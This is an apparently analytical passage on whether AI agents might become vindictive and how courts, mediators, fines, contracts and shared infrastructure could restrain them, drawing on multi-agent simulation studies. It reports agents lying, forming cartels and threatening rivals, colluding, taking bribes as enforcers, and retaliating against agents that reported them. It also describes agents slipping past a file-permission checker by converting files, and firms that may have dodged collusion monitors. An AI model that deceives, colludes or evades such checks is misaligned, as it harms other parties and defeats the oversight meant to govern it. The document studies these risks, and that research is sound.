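Small changes in a prompt can also greatly change behaviour. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models that anyone can download. Listing the same two moves in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. This was an extreme case. Changes that left the information the same altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as giving agents a selfish character, altered it in 56 of 111. The models' behaviour was therefore not random, but much of it depended on the prompt's content.

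Another possibility is that models repeat well-known results about people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers even though they lose money by doing so. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected more unfair offers after a prompt meant to induce sadness or disgust, much as people do in those moods. But the finding about people is so widely known that the models may have learned it from their training data.

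Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. A player who wanted the most points would then reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. Only one of the twelve models used that threshold. Another used the threshold that people usually use in the ordinary game, which suggests that it was following the familiar human pattern and not the new rules.

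The policy researcher Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes between bad behaviour that arises in a particular context and a goal that an agent pursues across many contexts. All the retaliation in these experiments could be of the first kind. To show a lasting preference for harming wrongdoers, researchers would need to follow one model through many situations, without giving it a human character or telling it to punish. They would also have to check whether it retaliates when doing so harms its own task, and after retaliation has stopped being useful. Researchers might be able to do this in a long-running simulation, such as the shared town in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), but not in a one-round game.

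AI agents might still become vindictive, because training can make them hostile even when they aren't prompted to be. Claude agents in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses, lied, formed cartels and threatened their rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed training in business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Threatening a competitor for profit is not revenge, but the case makes it more plausible that training could also make agents vengeful, as Macé and colleagues fear.

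Retaliation that depends on the situation can also do serious damage. Anderson warns that copies of one model tend to go wrong together, so whatever provokes one may provoke them all. In a human feud, a calmer relative might talk the family out of the next killing, but a group of copies is less likely to include one that would restrain the others.

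## Courts, mediators and sanctions in simulated societies of AI agents

If copies of one model cannot restrain each other, something outside them may have to. Researchers have begun to give AI agents courts, mediators, fines and contracts. They can simulate the same society many times and change only one rule, which nobody could do in Albania or medieval England.

### A town with four crimes

David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin built one such society for *Guardrails Between Agents*. Ten agents lived in a simulated town, and each took one turn per game hour. They had 39 tools for actions such as talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. All ten agents ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. The researchers chose Grok as the hardest case because all ten Grok agents in an earlier simulation without law enforcement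 had died within four days.

The researchers compared preventing crimes with punishing them. For prevention, the software blocked a crime before it took effect. For punishment, it let the crime happen, but a victim or witness could report it, and the offender received a penalty if the report was proven. In one version of punishment, proof depended on witnesses, and the chance of proving a crime matched how often police in New South Wales take legal action over such crimes. In the other, every action left a signed entry in a record, so a report of a real crime always succeeded.

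In the first study, prevention necessarily stopped every crime because it blocked the tools used to commit them. A signed record without any enforcement made no clear difference. Some runs allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one of these the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. A ban therefore has to cover every harmful act, not just the usual one.

The second study made crime more rewarding and added punishment. The table gives totals for five runs under each rule.

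| Rule | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, witness proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Punishment seems to have made things worse, but one agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of the crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when they could be punished, and fewest when proof was certain. That looks like deterrence, but it may be partly chance because the runs varied so much (from 2 crimes to 123 under the signed record).

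Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station first. The third study let them report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. Witnesses proved 21 of 50 reports, and the signed record proved 36 of 39. Agents committed 154 crimes in the witness version and 118 in the record version. The agents in the record version had also read that a reported crime "is always proven", so this warning may have deterred them as much as the record did.

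Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in this study. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, so penalized agents typically reoffended on their next turn. Only eight penalties were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run.

Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them, 61 times in the second study and 32 times in the third. The researchers call this retribution, but some of the attacks may not have been, because Anchor attacked so often that it would by chance have hit some agents that had reported it. A single run accounted for 25 of the attacks.

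### Why crime still paid

An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay at work. If a report of the act was proven, the offender lost 210 points. Only a third of crimes were reported, so the average penalty per act was smaller than the gain.

| Proof | Chance that a report succeeds | Expected penalty | Expected profit from the crime | Share of crimes that victims must report to remove the profit |
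|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | 100% | 0.33 × 210 = 69 | 11 | 38% |
| Witnesses | 48.6% | 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34 | 46 | 78% |

The signed record nearly made intimidation unprofitable, and a few more reports or a penalty of 243 would have done so. But neither change would probably have stopped Anchor, which treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a loss in its written reasoning. When the researchers removed all effects of influence, crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

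Other agents do respond to penalties. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI merchants that write their own product listings. Under pressure from competitors, merchants told to be honest still invented product features in 63–80% of listings. The researchers then had the platform lower a merchant's rating after customer complaints, which reduced the merchant's sales. Merchants invented far less once a fall in their rating triggered a note asking them to reconsider what they had been doing. Stating the rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. A penalty may therefore work on an agent that wants what it has lost and can connect the loss with its own conduct.

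Fines also worked on agents that were trying to make money. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Institutional AI* (2026), two AI-run firms chose how much of two products to make in each round. They could collude without communicating if each took over one product. The researchers published a "governance graph" showing how a firm could move from good standing to a warning, a fine and then suspension, and how it could return. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. Software monitored public sales data and applied the steps automatically, so nobody had to report anything.

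Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 44% of runs where the firms received only a written ban. It fell to 5.6% with the governance graph. The software issued 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times.

The software detected collusion partly by measuring how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The researchers used the same two measures to judge whether collusion had fallen, so some firms may have learned to avoid the signs of collusion while still colluding. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests a real change, although the fines account for part of the fall.

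### A dishonest host

In all these experiments, whoever judged the agents was honest. The fourth study in *Guardrails Between Agents* dropped that assumption. It divided the ten agents among three organisations, A, B and C. Anchor belonged to C. In some runs C also hosted the platform, so C blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. When C did this honestly, there were no crimes.

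In five other runs, a script made the host cheat. The host let C's own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence, and filed a false report against an innocent agent from A or B every four game hours. Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organisation. The host upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints and all 55 of its own false reports, each of which led to the punishment of an innocent agent.

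The researchers also tried the same cheats without a central host. Each organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and a conviction needed the agreement of every organisation except the accused agent's own. None of these runs had any crimes or false convictions.

The researchers acknowledge that both results followed from the design. The arrangement without a host also faced only one dishonest organisation. Under its rules, B and C together could convict an innocent agent from A, and C alone could save a guilty one by refusing to confirm the crime.

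The design left open how the victims would react. Complaints from A's and B's agents rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected these agents to stop complaining and strike back. They attempted five crimes against C's agents, compared with six when the host was honest. None proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, though they could have.

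This is weak evidence that the agents had no wish for revenge. Their instructions said that the platform would refuse any crime, and for A and B this was true, so retaliation was pointless. The provocation was also fairly mild, since each agent from A or B suffered on average about one crime and two false convictions in a run. The agents also did not propose removing anyone, which is stronger evidence because that remedy was open to them.

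All four studies provide limited evidence because they used one model and at most five runs for each rule, and because a single agent instructed to seek conflict dominated the results. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping system that performed best, and all three designed the rules it enforces. They did register their predictions beforehand and publish every run. But the agents could not attack the system itself, so the studies do not show how secure it is.

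Agents can abuse enforcement rules even when the enforcer is honest. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which models that had learned to misbehave in one narrow way worked out on their own how to misuse the rules against others. The most robust system combined evidence from many rounds and reduced an offender's reputation by increasing amounts, so an agent could not ruin another with one false accusation.

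### Enforcers that take bribes

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested whether AI enforcers become corrupt without a script telling them to, unlike C's host, which had one. They ran 4,320 public goods games, each with five players and 15 rounds. One player, the leader, could fine the others, and they could send the leader private payments. Accepting a payment did not oblige the leader to do anything in return.

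Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, fined free riders who offered them no payment an average of 7.7 points, and those who offered one an average of 1.8. Suppose a player gets back half a point for each point he contributes. If he contributes all 10 of his points, he loses 5, so a fine of 7.7 makes free riding the worse choice. If he instead pays the leader 1 point and is fined 1.8, he loses 2.8 by free riding, less than he would lose by contributing.

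Some leaders had instructions to put the group's earnings first. They fined everyone less, but free riders who offered payments still received smaller fines than those who didn't, averaging 0.7 instead of 2.3.

In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, members almost never offered bribes, but leaders often fined them so heavily that the group lost much of what it had gained from cooperation.

Publishing the contributions, offers and fines did not reliably help. In games where the researchers added a player that never contributed and offered the leader one point every round, group earnings were 12–15% lower with publication under most Luna leaders and 4–9% lower under the Claude leaders. Luna members who could see the bribes offered many more of their own. The public record in the town had worked because the other organisations could refuse to accept a crime, whereas the members here could watch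 the leader take bribes but could not overrule or replace it.

### A market with eight sets of rules

Punishment after the event also did poorly in a marketplace that Ng and Shen (2026) describe in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents could each make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, but gained only from consuming the other two, which were worth 3 per unit to them. An agent that made two units and traded them fairly therefore gained 4. An agent could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing.

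The researchers ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. After round 50 they began adding agents that always cheated, 16 in all. The table shows the average gain of an honest agent.

| Rules | First 50 rounds, no added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with rising fines | 318 | 1,288 |
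| No special rules | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

The mediator was software. If both partners handed it a trade, it carried out the exchange so that neither could cheat. It charged nothing, and agents used it for 58% of their trades.

A victim that went to court gave up 1 point as a fee, then received 3 points if it won or lost another 2 if it didn't. It therefore stood to gain 2 points or lose 3, and should have sued only if it thought its chance of winning was above 60%. An agent could also spend 1 point to take 3 from a cheat, but it got nothing back.

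Ng and Shen think that the fee discouraged victims from suing, and that each agent left others to bear the cost of punishing. This could explain why the court and the sanctions did little good, but not why agents did so much worse with them than with no special rules, since a court that nobody uses should do no harm. Both markets were also far behind before the researchers added any cheats. Honest agents may have been punishing one another, or the extra choices may have distracted them from trading. The researchers ran each set of rules only once, so chance may also have contributed.

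The researchers then tried to disrupt the mediated market with AI agents that spread suspicion. The most effective attack cited real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It reduced honest agents' gains by 13%. But the crudest attack raised those gains by 14%, which is another reason not to read much into differences of this size.

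### Leaving punishment to others

Other experiments show more clearly how agents avoid the burden of enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues found that most people came to prefer a group with punishments and rewards to one without.

Each game had seven copies of one model and lasted 15 rounds. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, three older models that answer without reasoning at length, chose the group with sanctions at least 97% of the time and never contributed little enough to be counted as free riders. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose that group only 28% of the time and was a free rider in 69% of its decisions.

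The three cooperative models hardly punished anyone. Llama gave about 17 rewards for each punishment, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded. These agents needed little threat of punishment to cooperate, so their success does not show that they would enforce the rules against a determined free rider.

Reasoning was not always harmful: o3-mini on its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The difference between models that reason at length and those that don't may also have been temporary. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that newer models of both kinds usually defect in one-off games.

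### Mediators that make the move themselves

Tewolde and colleagues then tested which institutions could change that. They had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In their version of the dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Suppose it cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too, because both then cooperate, but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator also defects. The mediator carries out the threat of retaliation, so the threat is credible even if neither agent is vindictive.

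A contract instead changes the payoffs. If the agents agree beforehand that a lone defector will give its partner 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the partner with 2, so defecting no longer benefits the defector. This works like a wergild that both sides agree on before anyone is hurt. In the experiment, the agents themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

The next table shows the results on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results when the researchers simulated users gradually switching to whichever models scored best.

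| Institution | Score with all six models | Score after switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with longer histories | 0.23 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did badly partly because a good record helped an agent so little. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They defected against 80–100% of partners that had just defected against another agent.

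Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval*, but in the marketplace they did worse than having no special rules. Each game in *CoopEval* needed one agreement, and the software then made the payments. In the marketplace, agents had to negotiate each contract separately, and they broke 21% of those that fell due. They made less than a quarter as many trades as they did without contracts.

These mediators have little in common with a leopard-skin chief except that the parties choose whether to use them. The chief could not make one Nuer family hand over its cattle or stop the other from taking revenge. The software mediator holds both sides' goods, or makes both sides' moves, and an agent that has delegated to it cannot withdraw. Agents also cannot overpower the mediator the way powerful chieftains overpowered the Icelandic courts, because the researchers gave them no way to attack it.

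## Whether shared enforcement could make vindictive AI agents unnecessary

In some of these simulations, agents that never retaliated were safe because software made cheating impossible or unprofitable. A developer who could count on such protection outside the simulations would have no reason to want a vindictive agent. But training might produce one anyway, and any real institution will miss some wrongs.

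### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Vengefulness is spite towards those the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent that punishes only to prevent further offences is not vengeful in this sense, however harsh it is.

Four reasons have been proposed for why training might favour spite. One is deterrence, as when someone fights over a stolen cow. If others know that an agent will accept heavy losses in a fight, they give way to it, and it scores better.

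Competition can favour spite even if nobody notices it. If a developer keeps whichever of two agents scores higher, an agent losing 50–55 can win 46–45 by giving up 4 points to lower its rival's score by 10. *neuralFOMO* (2025) includes an exchange in which the model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move. One exchange cannot show whether the model was retaliating or trying to stay ahead.

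Agents may also copy people, who often retaliate when it does them no good. Or training may generalise badly. If every agent in training threatens to end cooperation forever after a single offence, no agent offends or has to carry out the threat. Training then never corrects the threat's severity, and an agent could carry it out after the first honest mistake following release.

Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, or remove vengeful examples from the training data. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work. They also see a risk that rivals would make worse offers to agents they know are mild, but expect the effect to be small because rivals often wouldn't know or wouldn't react.

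### A court for the stolen cow

In the opening example, a thief gains 10 by stealing a cow. Revenge would make the thief lose 15 and the owner lose 6. If a court imposes a loss of 40 for every theft it proves, and it proves a share *q* of thefts, the thief's expected gain before any revenge is 10 − 40*q*. The court alone therefore deters him if it proves more than a quarter of thefts. A weaker court still reduces the threat of revenge needed to deter him. The table assumes that revenge can follow whether or not the court acts.

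| Share of thefts proved | Thief's expected result without revenge | Chance of revenge needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | above 67% |
| 10% | +6 | above 40% |
| 20% | +2 | above 13% |
| 30% | −2 | none |

In the last row, vindictiveness prevents no thefts but still does harm. Suppose one cow in ten wanders off and a vindictive owner always blames his neighbour. With each mistake, the owner loses 6 and the neighbour loses 15, a combined average of 2.1 per cow.

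The court can restrain him too if it treats revenge as a wrong. If half of all revenge attacks are proved in court, his expected loss from retaliating rises by 20 to 26. He then retaliates only if he values each unit of the other man's suffering at more than 1.7, up from 0.4.

This changes when the owner knows who committed a theft but the court cannot prove it. A thief who can choose his method will steal in that way, which puts the owner back in the top row of the table, where a reputation for revenge is as useful as ever. If nobody knows who the thief was, vindictiveness doesn't help, because the owner can only guess whom to attack.

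A biased judge can leave the owner worse off than no judge. Suppose he convicts his own cousins of only 5% of their thefts but punishes half of all revenge against them. A cousin then gains 8 on average by stealing, while the owner loses 26 instead of 6 by taking revenge. An owner whose threats used to deter the cousins may no longer dare to carry them out. The dishonest host in the simulated town similarly excused its own agents and convicted innocent ones.

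### What shared infrastructure could take over

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training an agent to behave well with training drivers. Roads also need traffic lights and number plates, and the paper proposes shared technical systems outside the agents as equivalents. It does not discuss revenge, but several of its proposals would handle tasks that feuding families had to handle themselves.

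An ID linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company would help a victim blame the right party. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers, would remove some opportunities to cheat. A reporting system would pass complaints to someone able to act on them, and a rollback would undo a harmful transaction. If rollbacks returned six stolen cows in ten, a theft would be worth 4 on average instead of 10, and a court would need to prove only slightly more than a tenth of thefts. The owner's expected loss would also fall to 4, so he would have less to avenge.

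Chan and colleagues acknowledge that software that enforces a contract can act only on facts it receives in digital form, so it may not be able to check whether a builder did good work. They also acknowledge that a rollback can't heal an injury, and that owners may watch their agents less carefully if they can easily undo mistakes. Certificates can also mislead. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and the economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

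Shared enforcement can also be too slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, but warns that such remedies work only at human speed. Agents that trade every second could do a lot of damage before an arbitrator began reviewing the case.

### What contracts cannot cover

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that even the best rules would leave self-interested agents short of what they could achieve together. They build on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, agreements that do not cover every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the same theory to the goals people give AI systems. People manage with incomplete contracts partly because law and custom fill the gaps.

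In Huang and colleagues' main example, two firms use AI agents to build software together. A contract can make both agents contribute, but it can't detect how hard they work. Suppose each firm earns 5 if both agents contribute with little effort. Hard work by one agent adds 2 to each firm's earnings but costs its own firm 3. If both work hard, each firm ends with 6. But whatever the other agent does, each agent can earn its own firm 1 more by slacking, so both slack and each firm ends with 5.

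An agent that cared about the other firm could do better. Huang and colleagues describe a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff. Hard work lowers its own firm's payoff by 1 but raises the total payoff by 1, so the agent works hard if λ is above 1.

Their theorem covers any mechanism *M*, meaning a set of rules, fines, payments or recommendations. A mechanism can tell some situations apart but not others, and it must apply the same rule to those that look alike to it, even when the best action differs between them. The theorem assumes that, under every mechanism, there is some chance of a situation where at least one self-interested agent would gain by departing from the best outcome. Then

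Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\* − *W*(*M*)] > 0,

where *W*\* is the highest possible total payoff, *W*(*M*) is the highest total that self-interested agents can sustain under the mechanism, and E is the average over all situations. Huang and colleagues call Δ the cooperation gap. They show that agents with a high enough λ can close it.

The argument rests mostly on the assumption that no mechanism can make the best outcome stable in every situation. Anyone who accepts this has almost accepted the conclusion, and the theorem alone does not show that the gap is large. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything that matters or if the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They wrote in May 2026 that no "realistic" mechanism could close the gap. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* for ICML, a machine learning conference,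 uses "common" instead, which is easier to defend.

They also tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The table gives average scores out of 100 for reaching the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
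| Maximise the group's payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row is weak evidence for prosocial values, because the researchers told those agents to pursue exactly what they were measuring. The agents in the middle row, which had neither instruction, did badly without a contract but very well with one, whether or not anybody enforced it. For them, agreeing on what to do seems to have mattered more than the threat of a penalty.

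Enforcement mattered for agents told to be selfish, but they looked for gaps in it. In a fishing game where software capped every catch at an agreed limit, these agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds.

The theorem is not an argument for vindictive agents. A partner that could see the slacking might punish it where a court could not, but this would help only if the partner judged correctly and the punishment did not start a fight. Prosocial agents are vulnerable too, since a single selfish agent can ruin a group of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues object that prosocial methods depend on well-meaning developers and users, so they prefer mechanisms that work for self-interested agents.

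### Punishing without wanting to do harm

An agent that can never punish is easy to exploit wherever a court can't help. Macé and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and object only to agents that value the harm it causes. But threats from an owner who takes no satisfaction in revenge are not credible on their own.

A cow's owner can make his threats to punish theft credible with a deposit. Suppose he leaves 7 with a third party, who keeps the money if he fails to punish a proven theft. After a theft, his payoff is −16 if he punishes the thief and −17 if he does not, so he punishes. A thief who knows about the deposit leaves the cow alone. Unlike a vindictive owner, this owner has no reason to act before anyone has proved the theft, or to do more harm than he must to get the deposit back.

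An extortionist could use the same device by depositing money that he would lose unless he burned the barn of anyone who refused to pay him. The third party would have to reject such deposits, which would make it a kind of judge.

Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good tests to distinguish an agent that punishes as a matter of policy from one that wants to do harm.

### Punishing something that can be copied

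Human courts can usually assume that an offender will still be the same person tomorrow and will mind being punished, but neither is certain with an AI agent.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat its customers once and start again under a new name. A good reputation brings in business that the agent would lose by cheating, but it also gives the agent more to steal, because customers trust it with more. Suppose its reputation earns it 5 a month, a new identity costs 2, and rebuilding trust takes six months. Cheating then costs it 32, so it stays honest unless it can steal more than that. If it can rebuild trust in one month, cheating costs only 7. Requiring a deposit of 25, which an agent forfeits if it cheats, would bring the cost back to 32, but honest agents would have to tie up the same money.

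Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list possible punishments for agents. An authority could lower an agent's score in training, take away its tools or memory, or exclude it from a market. But they warn that a developer could respond to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing a slightly altered "Model A.1" with a clean record.

The effect of punishment also depends on the kind of agent. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which price-setting programs that learned from their profits colluded less as the penalty for collusion rose. A language-model agent acts on its prompt and profile, and *Guardrails Between Agents* suggests that a punishment that changes neither may not change the agent's behavior.

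*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes three ways to treat an exact copy of an agent: as a new supplier, as a temporary worker with no account of its own, or as a successor that inherits the original's commitments. If copies inherit commitments, an agent cannot escape a duty by copying itself. Holding copies liable resembles holding a killer's kin liable, though it is less unfair when the fault lies in the model, because every copy shares it. If one owner's instructions caused the harm, copies working for other people have done nothing wrong.

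Holding owners liable avoids part of the problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would tie each agent to a legally responsible person. Authorities could restrict or revoke the agent's permissions, and that person would still be legally liable. An owner who has to pay 40 for each proven wrong has good reason to rewrite the instructions of an agent that ignores punishment.

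Some agents may have no owner anyone can find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or halt its software, if it could find all the copies.

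With software, blocking a wrong is often easier than punishing it. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave agents a confidential file and a choice of specialists. An outside specialist usually earned them more points than an internal one, but they could not send the file outside without permission. The table covers 384 runs under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Runs with a violation |
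|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checks the original permission | 0 |

The software that checked labels failed because agents could sometimes change the label by converting the file. The software that checked the original permission blocked attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the job properly. The written rule worked just as well here because the agents never tried to break it, but only the software would have helped with an agent that ignored rules.

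### When nobody can enforce the judgment

All these proposals need an institution stronger than the parties it judges. States have no such institution above them, and a sufficiently powerful AI system might be able to ignore any court, as the great chieftains of Iceland did.

The World Trade Organization rules on trade disputes but has no force of its own to carry out its rulings. If a member does not comply with a ruling against it, the organization can authorise the injured state to retaliate with trade restrictions of equal value. This is close to an eye for an eye, but with a ruling required first. The victim still has to do the punishing. In 2007, in a dispute over online gambling, arbitrators limited Antigua's retaliation against the United States to $21 million a year. That is a tiny sum for the American economy, so the ruling gave Antigua very little leverage.

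Powerful agents in this position would need some ability to punish each other, but a taste for punishment would make peace harder. Suppose two equally strong agents both want a resource worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it and loses 20 either way, so each can expect 30. Both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30 to fighting. But if each also counts every unit the other gets as a loss of 0.5 to itself, neither will accept less than about 43. If each minds the other's gain as much as it values its own, both will accept only an exactly even split, and a small disagreement about who deserves what can start a war.

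A reputation for revenge is most valuable in these conditions, but vindictiveness can also do the most damage in them. The deposit that made a mild owner's threat credible helps little here unless both sides trust a third party to hold it. Chan and colleagues suggest that future agents running AI companies could bind themselves not to build systems above a certain capability without enough safeguards, as long as the others did the same. They also point out that if such a promise depends on how an agent has been modified, the agent's user may be able to escape it by shutting the agent down.

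### Agents trained before the institutions exist

Even a strong court may come too late to change existing agents. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents will generally try to keep the ones they have. If motives formed early in training become lasting goals, an agent that learned to retaliate when no court would help it might still want to retaliate after a court could help, much as the habit of retaliation may have outlived its use on the Canadian prairies.

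Training agents in isolation is not obviously safer. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that a system trained to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback will be poorly prepared for a world that reacts to it. Such an agent might not be vengeful, but it would have no practice in settling disputes or relying on shared rules.

Nobody yet knows how much early training matters. If it matters a great deal, developers would have to predict which early motives a training method will produce and which will survive in the finished system. If it matters little, they could still reduce spite by changing what training rewards, for instance by using fewer contests that only the highest scorer wins. That change could help in either case, and Macé and colleagues think some steps of this kind may be a small enough burden for developers to accept even before anyone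 has settled the question.
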